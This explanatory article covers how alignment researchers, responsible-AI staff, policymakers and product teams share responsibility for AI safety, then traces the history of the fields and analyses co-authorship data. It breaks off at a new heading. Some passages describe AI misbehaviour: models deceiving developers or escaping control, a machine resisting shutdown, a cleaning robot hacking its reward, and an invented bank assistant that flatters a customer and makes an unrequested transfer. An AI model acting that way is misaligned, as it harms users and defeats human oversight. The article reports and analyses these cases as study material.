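# Who is responsible for AI safety: alignment researchers, responsible-AI teams, policymakers and product teams

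## What are the four groups, and what can it mean to be responsible for safety?

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. Four groups do most of this work. Alignment researchers try to make AI models do what people intend. Responsible-AI researchers and staff work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Policymakers write and enforce rules, and product teams turn models into something people can use. The two research groups have separate origins. All four groups tend to mean different harms by "safety", and they often work for different employers, so it can be unclear who should look for a particular harm, who may halt a product because of it, and who answers for it afterwards.

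AI safety has no agreed definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest one, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. They argue that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, yet these researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

### The four groups

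Alignment researchers worry mostly that a very capable model might do something nobody wanted, such as deceive its developers or escape their control. They also study whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Their work forms a large part of what researchers usually call "AI safety". *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts papers by field, counts a paper as AI safety if it aims to align, interpret or secure very capable systems so that they do not pursue the wrong goals, help people do harm, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The usual tools are training methods that draw on human ratings, tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and red-teaming, in which testers act as ill-intentioned users. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes as a weakness that researchers often treat alignment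 as a property to verify and use test scores in place of moral judgements.

Alignment researchers work in AI companies, non-profit laboratories and universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two research fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, and gathered many of the papers for their comparison from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

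Responsible AI has clearer academic homes, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. People in responsible AI work in universities and company teams, and their research field is called AI ethics. They address harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Their typical tools are audits for bias and "model cards", short documents that describe a model and its limits. Some researchers also involve the people a system affects in its design, a practice that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost entirely absent from AI safety research. AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study privacy, misuse and ways of explaining a model's decisions.

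The boundary between safety and ethics research depends partly on who defines it. *Whose Safety?* classifies research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of the most advanced systems. Its finding that research on race belongs to ethics therefore follows partly from its definitions, as the study acknowledges.

Policymakers are legislators, regulators and public AI institutes. They tend to use "safety" most broadly of the four groups. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) observes that influential international reports often use the word for the full range of risks from advanced AI. Policymakers' tools include laws, technical standards, liability rules and demands for disclosure. A company's in-house policy staff, who deal with governments on its behalf, are not in this group.

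Product teams are the engineers, designers and managers who build an AI product and track its use and growth. To them, a safe product is roughly one that works reliably, keeps data private and does not produce illegal or offensive material. They rely on filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, limits on what the system can access, and monitoring. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes developers of AI systems as often the final link between safety advice and daily operation. These developers work with safety tools that overlap and often do not work together, and the lack of standards makes the tools slower and more expensive to add.

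Safety engineers, who come from older fields, use "safety" in yet another way. They distinguish what a system must do from what it must not cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment research confuses the two. For example, an assistant that faithfully carries out every instruction meets a requirement but may still injure somebody.

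The groups overlap. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, studies both research fields and lists both a university and the AI company Google DeepMind as employers. An engineer who builds a bias test inside a product team belongs to two groups, as does a company team that handles both fairness and alignment.

### The life of a model

Many current products use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes how such a model is developed in overlapping stages, which different companies sometimes carry out.

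Developers and data workers first collect examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. Responsible-AI researchers care about this stage because filtering can remove private information and a record of the data's sources helps others trace later faults. Alignment researchers may want dangerous knowledge removed. In pre-training, engineers then run the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These engineers don't necessarily belong to any of the four groups, but their choices affect everything that follows.

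Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. Alignment researchers usually do much of this work, but product teams also care about it because training on the same ratings can make a model more pleasant to use.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation until the model meets their specifications. Alignment researchers test for deception and dangerous abilities, while responsible-AI staff look for hateful output and unequal treatment. Public institutes may also run their own tests.

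Someone must then decide whether to release the model, and in a company this is usually an executive. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to set limits on acceptable risk and check them whenever they make such a "go/no-go" decision.

Product teams take over when the model becomes part of a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The product team may work at a different company from the model's developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the companies that adapt a model for a particular use "deployers" and says they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Yet they adapt the model for the settings in which harm occurs.

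After release, the product team collects feedback, monitors performance and issues updates. Regulators often become involved at this stage, after a complaint or an accident, although some legal duties apply earlier. This sequence fits less well for AI agents, which plan and act on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents blur the boundaries between the stages, and that tests before release poorly predict what an agent will do in operation.

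### Task, authority and accountability

Being "responsible for safety" can mean three things. A person may have the task of doing the work. They may have the authority to make decisions, including stopping a release. Or they may have accountability, meaning they must answer for the result. A programmer who writes and sells a small program alone has all three. In a large AI project, a researcher may run the test, an executive may decide how to respond to the results, and a different company may have to answer to the person harmed.

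*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that organisations write down who owns each job, from model design and validation to deployment approval, incident response and redress for users. Validation is a task, approval is a form of authority, and redress is part of accountability, so a chart that lists only tasks would leave out authority and accountability.

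Barrett and colleagues use "three lines of defence" to address the same problem inside a company. The first line is the research team, which reports to the chief executive. The second is risk management, which can include the legal, technical safety and security teams, and the third is internal audit. The second and third lines report to the board of directors or one of its committees, so the people who check the work can raise concerns without going through the people who build it. But a reporting line does not by itself let anyone stop a product. The guidance also repeats a question from the US standards agency NIST about whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the AI's use.

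The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what happened, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose penalties. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this account: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have made the mistake. For example, a company officer may have to answer for an engineer's error because of the officer's position.

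Experts have views about where responsibility ought to lie. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 AI risks to a panel of 272 experts over three rounds, letting the experts see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. On a five-point scale, the median rating for the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored as high on most. People affected by AI systems got only 2 or 3 for responsibility across most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Finance was among the most vulnerable sectors. (Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to the paper had no influence on the results.)

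These ratings record what experts think should happen. Each score combines an actor's obligation to act, its capability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. A company therefore cannot use a high score for "developers" to determine which of its teams should run a test, or who should have the power to act on a bad result.

### The problem of many hands

Dividing up the work can make it hard to hold any one person morally responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands" in government, where many officials contribute to decisions in many ways. The usual responses were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging each person by whether they helped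 to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

This test rules out some familiar excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, until nobody is responsible. But he concedes that the test is limited, because the faults of individuals, even added together, can look small beside the damage an organisation does. Knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it may have belonged to different people. He proposes naming overseers in advance to watch for flaws in the organisation's structure and get them changed. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but he admits that these conflict, since knowing more may mean depending more on the people they oversee.

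Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. She wrote that when many hands produce an accident, its most immediate causes may lie far from the "locus of decision making". Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues summarise the four levels at which she saw this happen: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers write different parts of the software, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in its connection to the code. Machine learning adds another level, because a product can contain a ready-made model that many people helped build.

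The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is a standard example. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. It says investigators found it hard to blame any single person, but that this does not clear everyone, since many of those involved could have acted differently. Cooper and colleagues also consider it difficult to trace a harm back through reused models, but they regard this as a technical challenge that people can meet.

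### An invented example: the bank's assistant

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's foundation model. The assistant can read accounts and move money. In its first months, four things go wrong. It shows one customer another customer's data. It gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect. It agrees with a customer's plan to put all her savings into a single risky investment. It also carries out a transfer that nobody asked for.

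Several groups would see the data leak as their concern. Responsible-AI staff would call it a privacy harm. Alignment researchers might ask whether the model had memorised the data in training, and the bank's product team would check whether the assistant had access to the wrong records. A data-protection regulator would probably take an interest too.

Unequal advice is most clearly a responsible-AI problem. To detect it, someone would have to send the assistant the same questions in the standard language and in the dialect, then compare the answers. The bank knows which dialects its customers use, but the model's developer may be better equipped to run the test and retrain the model.

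Alignment researchers call the third failure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The product team might miss it, because a customer who is told that her plan is excellent may well leave a good rating.

Alignment researchers would also see the unrequested transfer as their responsibility, because the agent acted on its own. The product team could be responsible too, because it gave the assistant the power to move money. If a criminal had tricked the assistant into making the transfer, security staff would see it as their responsibility, and some definitions would no longer count it as a safety failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, for example, limits safety to unintended harm.

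Each failure so far would be recognised by at least one group. But suppose the assistant approves bad plans more readily when customers write in the dialect. A sycophancy test in the standard language would not reveal this, and neither would a dialect test that counted only factual errors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the fields split the work along the lines of "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", both can miss problems like this one, which involve fairness and alignment together.

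A **gap** is a harm that no group tests for, or that no group with authority acts on. The dialect speakers' bad plans are a gap of the first kind. The second kind would arise if an analyst at the bank found the unequal advice and reported it to a product manager who could not retrain the model, while the model's developer considered the problem the bank's responsibility. The analyst would have done the task, but the customers would still get the worse advice. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that incident reports should ask who decided as well as what the model did. Only asking who decided would reveal this second kind of gap.

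An **overlap** is a problem that two or more groups work on, whether they help one another, hinder one another or repeat one another's work. The data leak is an overlap. The groups help one another if the developer removes private data from training while the bank restricts the assistant's access to records. They repeat one another's work if two teams unknowingly build the same privacy test. They hinder one another if responsible-AI staff want the bank to delete customers' conversations quickly to protect privacy, but the people investigating the unrequested transfer need those conversations to find out what happened.

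## How did alignment and responsible AI become separate fields?

Responsible AI began with researchers who found that software already in use treated some groups of people worse than others, while alignment began with writers who asked what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. The two fields drew on different disciplines and funding sources, and they mostly ignored each other for years before coming into open conflict in 2023.

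### Fairness research from 2014 to 2018

In the early 2010s, employers, lenders and courts increasingly relied on machine learning, which uses patterns in past data to make predictions. If past decisions were prejudiced, the predictions could be too. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a workshop on the problem at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal on 12 December 2014. In their programme, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they discussed a White House report from that year, which warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They asked how to define fairness mathematically, how to remove bias without losing accuracy, and how to test whether an existing system complies with a policy. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who attended, had left her job in 2011 to study such questions. In *Fairness, accountability,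 and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that as far as she knew, nobody had been thinking about them when she left.

The field found its standard example in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Journalists obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years of being scored. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these percentages, treating medium and high scores as "higher risk":

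| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased based on the two middle rows, while the score's defenders cited results like those in the last row, where a label means about the same for both groups.

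Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can almost never satisfy both sides. The defenders wanted calibration: of the people given a 30% risk, about 30% should reoffend, in each group. The critics wanted balance: people who reoffend should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. A short version of the proof goes as follows. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of those who do not, and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so

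(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, that is, when the score never makes a mistake. In Broward County *p* was 51% for one group and 39% for the other, so any imperfect score had to be unfair in one sense or the other. The same is true of a human judge who estimates risks. Even after mathematics had made the choice clear, people still had to decide which sense of fairness to give up, which is one reason lawyers and social scientists became so important to the field.

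"Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Overall accuracy figures had hidden this gap. The study required no access to the companies' code, and it became a model for later audits.

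Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results at a new conference, then called FAT* and now ACM FAccT, which first met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The conference grew out of the 2014 workshop and others like it. The organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, law, the social sciences and government. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2018 survey, says that fairness and transparency had grown in two years from a niche topic with few papers to a major subfield.

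A second conference, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), had opened in New Orleans three weeks earlier. It invited papers on fairness and transparency, but also on value alignment, "human-level AI" and "controlling AI". It also held a public panel on the consequences of superhuman intelligence the evening before it began. In early 2018, a single conference could still plausibly cover both fields.

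### Alignment, from superintelligence to cleaning robots

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces alignment research back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

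Their central argument is that almost any goal gives a very capable machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. A machine told only to make paperclips might therefore turn everything it could reach into paperclips. People could not rely on correcting the mistake afterwards, so they would have to get the goal right before building the machine. Yudkowsky is the more pessimistic of the two and argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone.

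Many machine-learning researchers found this too speculative to work on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Olah, tried to give them something they could study. They wrote that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah's post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called most earlier discussion of safety risks hypothetical and speculative.

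"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every item it throws away, so it needs to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that researchers could start at once.

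"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Near the end it listed six "related problems": privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. It called research on these urgent and promising, and predicted "fruitful intersection" with its own. It also distinguished its work from that of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, which it placed in a "futurist community" that had paid little attention to modern machine learning.

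"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set fairness aside without hostility, but it defined an accident by what the designer had in mind. Under that definition, it is hard to call COMPAS's errors an accident, because the system could work exactly as its makers intended and still wrongly label black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Other cases fit both fields. To test distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues proposed building a speech recogniser that detects when its output is uncertain, and trying it on noisy and accented speech. A fairness researcher could have proposed nearly the same experiment, and would have asked whose accents were missing from the training data.

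### Money, venues and evidence

The fields also grew apart because different organisations supported them. *Mind the Gap!* attributes much of alignment's direction to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers behind *Concrete Problems*, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The first FAT* conference received money from the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, among others. Google, however, supported both fields. It employed three of the six *Concrete Problems* researchers and helped pay for FAT*.

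Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that alignment researchers often published their latest work as preprints and blog posts because they had no peer-reviewed conference of their own. This was quick and suited people outside universities, but a fairness researcher who followed only the usual conference proceedings would miss much of it. Later counts of papers and co-authors show how separate the two groups became.

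The two groups also disagreed about evidence. Fairness researchers typically studied systems already in use, so they could count the errors. They also drew on law and social theory to explain why the errors fell on particular people. Alignment researchers were often concerned with systems that did not exist yet, so they relied on arguments, mathematical models and experiments with simpler programs. Many in ethics saw this as speculation. Alignment researchers replied that if a failure could be irreversible, it should be studied before it happens.

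People often described the division as one between "near-term" and "long-term" problems. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, an interview with Dario Amodei and another researcher, Conn (2016) recalled that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

Some researchers rejected the distinction early on. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" (2019), called the divide a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between the two. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in "Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (2020), argued that the labels mix up four separate questions: whether a researcher studies present or much more advanced systems, whether the effects come soon or late, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Research on how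 today's recommendation systems could slowly damage democracy, for instance, concerns present technology but distant and uncertain effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, in "Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" (2022), later proposed specific ways the social and political harms of existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity.

These papers clarified the disagreement but did little to change its causes. A researcher could accept all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions and still depend on the same funder and submit to the same conference as before.

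### The Google departures and the letters of 2023

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which discussed problems with ever-larger language models: their energy use, the prejudices in text taken from the internet, and readers' tendency to find meaning in fluent text produced without understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, saying the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for doing so and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she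 had moved confidential files out of the company.

This was a dispute between a company and its ethics staff, and alignment researchers were not directly involved. It still affected relations between the fields, because it gave ethics researchers a reason to distrust safety work funded by AI companies. Gebru went on to found an independent institute, DAIR. At about the same time, Amodei and Olah, who had both moved to OpenAI, left to help found Anthropic, which would study safety by building large models itself.

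The quarrel became public in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. It listed "Stochastic Parrots" first in its first footnote and warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and liability for harm.

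Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper objected to the letter within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) supported the letter's proposal on watermarks, which they had made themselves, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This was somewhat unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda, lost jobs and damage to democracy. But it presented these mostly as future harms, and did not mention the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work was used to train it. The research institute Data & Society (2023), in *AI Harms Are Already Here*, sided with Gebru and colleagues and called for government regulation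 in place of self-regulation.

A second text, one sentence long, appeared on 30 May. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The press release added that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, but the sentence that people signed did not mention those harms.

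A few weeks later, ACM FAccT published its own statement, which asked policymakers to act on years of research into biased and inaccurate algorithms. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, the signatories included two former White House advisers on AI policy. Gebru, Buolamwini and Ó hÉigeartaigh signed, as did several researchers known for work on alignment, including David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Andrew Critch. So even during the most public disagreement between the fields, some people took both sets of problems seriously.

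### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The distraction complaint is that vivid stories about the end of humanity attract a large share of the limited money, talent and political attention available. These stories also suit AI companies, because a product that might destroy the world sounds very powerful and because they direct attention to the machine rather than the people who sell it. Gebru and colleagues insist that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Meanwhile, people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit or a job must wait until a danger that may never arrive has been dealt with, which *Mind the Gap!* calls "deferred justice".

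Concern about political attention had some basis in 2023. *Nature* published an editorial that June telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that existential risk had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street. The British government held an international summit on AI safety that November.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the complaint that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment and so leads to neglect of present harms. Even if such talk coincides with more hype and investment, it may not be the cause, since ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. And even if the talk did raise investment, present harms would not necessarily be neglected, because companies still have commercial reasons to care about failures that embarrass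 them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of the complaint in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

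On the whole, people who read headlines about existential risk from AI did not worry less about immediate harms, which suggests that catastrophe stories don't crowd out other concerns. The headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also slightly raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

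One exception came from the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the third and largest study found no such effect. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias.

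But the complaint is mainly about institutions, which the experiments did not test. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a foundation with a fixed budget cannot fund both fully, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. The experiments also tested only a handful of headlines, while a funder or legislator may hear the same argument for years from people they trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To settle that, someone would have to follow grants and legislative work over time and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

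### Does ethics research give engineers anything to implement?

The complaint in the other direction is that ethical critiques can be hard for engineers to use. An engineer can change a model's data, training objective, filters or tests. A paper may correctly conclude that a system reproduces historical injustice without identifying which of these to change. *Mind the Gap!* calls this the "scoping argument", meaning that words such as "justice" and "inclusivity" may be too vague for someone who has to alter a model. Precise definitions do not always help either, because the literature offers several measures of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it is usually impossible to satisfy them all.

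Ethics researchers can answer that they have produced plenty of practical tools. In a 2023 statement, ACM FAccT said that methods to design, audit or resist AI systems already exist, and asked policymakers to use them. "Gender Shades" is a good example. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for "Actionable Auditing" (2019), the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. The audit gave engineers an error rate to reduce and their employers a public reason to reduce it, though it did not tell the engineers how to fix their programs.

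They can also reply that engineers should not be the ones to choose between fairness measures. Whether a court should prefer calibrated scores or equal error rates depends on which mistakes a society is prepared to accept, and technical detail cannot settle that. Other recommendations are specific enough, but they are for legislators to implement rather than programmers. For example, Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models.

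Alignment researchers did not begin with precise specifications either. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, but could not say exactly what counts as a change. Depending on how the robot represents a room, a spinning fan might be a constant feature or a constant disturbance. But *Concrete Problems* did give engineers a set of small experiments to try. The complaint is therefore strongest against ethics papers that stop at criticism, and much weaker against work that includes a repeatable test.

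## What do published papers show about who studies what?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own field, and very few of those papers discuss the other field's arguments. AI companies publish mainly on how to train and test models, and much less on what happens once people use them. These findings come from studies that count papers and co-authors. The headline figures call for some caution because they depend on how each study sorted people into fields and on what companies choose to publish.

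### Who writes papers with whom?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, measured the separation between the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of twelve conferences. Nine cover machine learning or language technology in general, and the others are FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

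Their main measure was homophily, which here means the share of co-author pairs who work in the same field. Suppose three safety researchers, Ann, Ben and Cai, have all written papers with one another. Yas, an ethics researcher, has written with two others in ethics, Xan and Zoe. Cai and Xan have also written a paper together. Five of these six pairs work in the same field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%.

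Each field's own figure is lower because both totals include the cross-field link between Cai and Xan. Three of the safety researchers' four links are within their field (75%), and two of the ethics researchers' three links are within theirs (67%).

Some links would stay within a field even if people chose co-authors at random. Six people can form 15 pairs, six of which are within a field, so chance alone would give a homophily of about 40%. For two large groups of equal size, chance would give about 50%.

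The real network looks much like the invented one. Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These percentages imply that safety authors account for about 55.3% of the ends of links and ethics authors for 44.7%, so the chance level is about 0.553² + 0.447², or 51%. The gap between 51% and 83% is far too large to be due to chance, and the result also held up when they shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the links at random.

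They repeated the analysis with papers in place of people, linking two papers if they shared an author. Homophily fell to 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. They attribute the drop to people who write a safety paper with one group and an ethics paper with another, which connects papers whose other authors have never worked together.

### The authors who work in both fields

By Roytburg and Miller's own counts, about half of the authors in their network do not focus exclusively on one field, yet the paper describes the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between authors who do. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. Of these, 1,233 matched only safety terms, 1,003 matched only ethics terms, and 2,328, or 51%, were "mixed".

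It matters a great deal how these mixed authors entered the calculation. The published percentages give a strong clue. If 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within the field, they have 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 such links for every link that crosses between the fields. Ethics authors have 0.682/0.318 = 2.14. Overall homophily should then be

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%,

which is the published figure. The same calculation reproduces all their other homophily results to within rounding. This would be a remarkable coincidence if links to a third, mixed group had also counted. So Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one field.

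We can see the effect by adding Mo, who works in both fields and has written with Ann and with Xan. If we leave Mo out of the calculation, homophily remains 83%. If we count Mo as a safety researcher, six of the eight links are within a field, or 75%. If we count Mo as a specialist in neither field, five of the eight links join specialists in the same field, or 63%. The 83.1% therefore either leaves out half of the authors or treats people who work in both fields as working in one. The true share of collaborations between specialists in the same field is probably lower, but we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

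Mixed papers are much rarer than mixed authors. Only 609 papers (9.5%) matched terms from both fields, and only 9% of the authors with a single paper were mixed. Many people apparently write separate safety and ethics papers. If authors picked their subjects at random, nearly 60% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed, and a larger share of those with three. The observed share was 51%, so authors do specialise, but much less strictly than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests.

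However, the 51% probably overstates how many people do serious work in both fields, because an alignment researcher could count as a mixed author by using one word from the list of ethics terms, such as "misinformation" or "transparency", in a single paper.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors were part of 88.1% of these chains, and the best-connected 1% were part of 58.0%. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people who link them. The abstract attributes "more than 85%" of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.

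This is true, but hardly specific to safety and ethics. When they shuffled the labels and left the co-authorships unchanged, the top 5% carried 86.4% of the chains, and the top 1% carried 52.9%. A few prolific people connect almost any two groups of researchers in this network. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the top 5%'s share to 50.8% with the real labels and 47.5% with shuffled ones.

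Homophily, the share of links that join authors in the same field, gives better evidence that prominent authors connect the fields. It rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, so those authors' links must have crossed between the fields more often than other people's.

The pattern is less clear in the distances between authors. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected within five links to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent distance between the fields comes from ethics researchers being only loosely connected to one another.

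The sample leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, so it may miss some of the most isolated alignment researchers, who often publish outside conferences. That would make the fields look closer than they are. Co-authorship also can't show whether people read and use each other's work.

### Do the papers discuss the other field?

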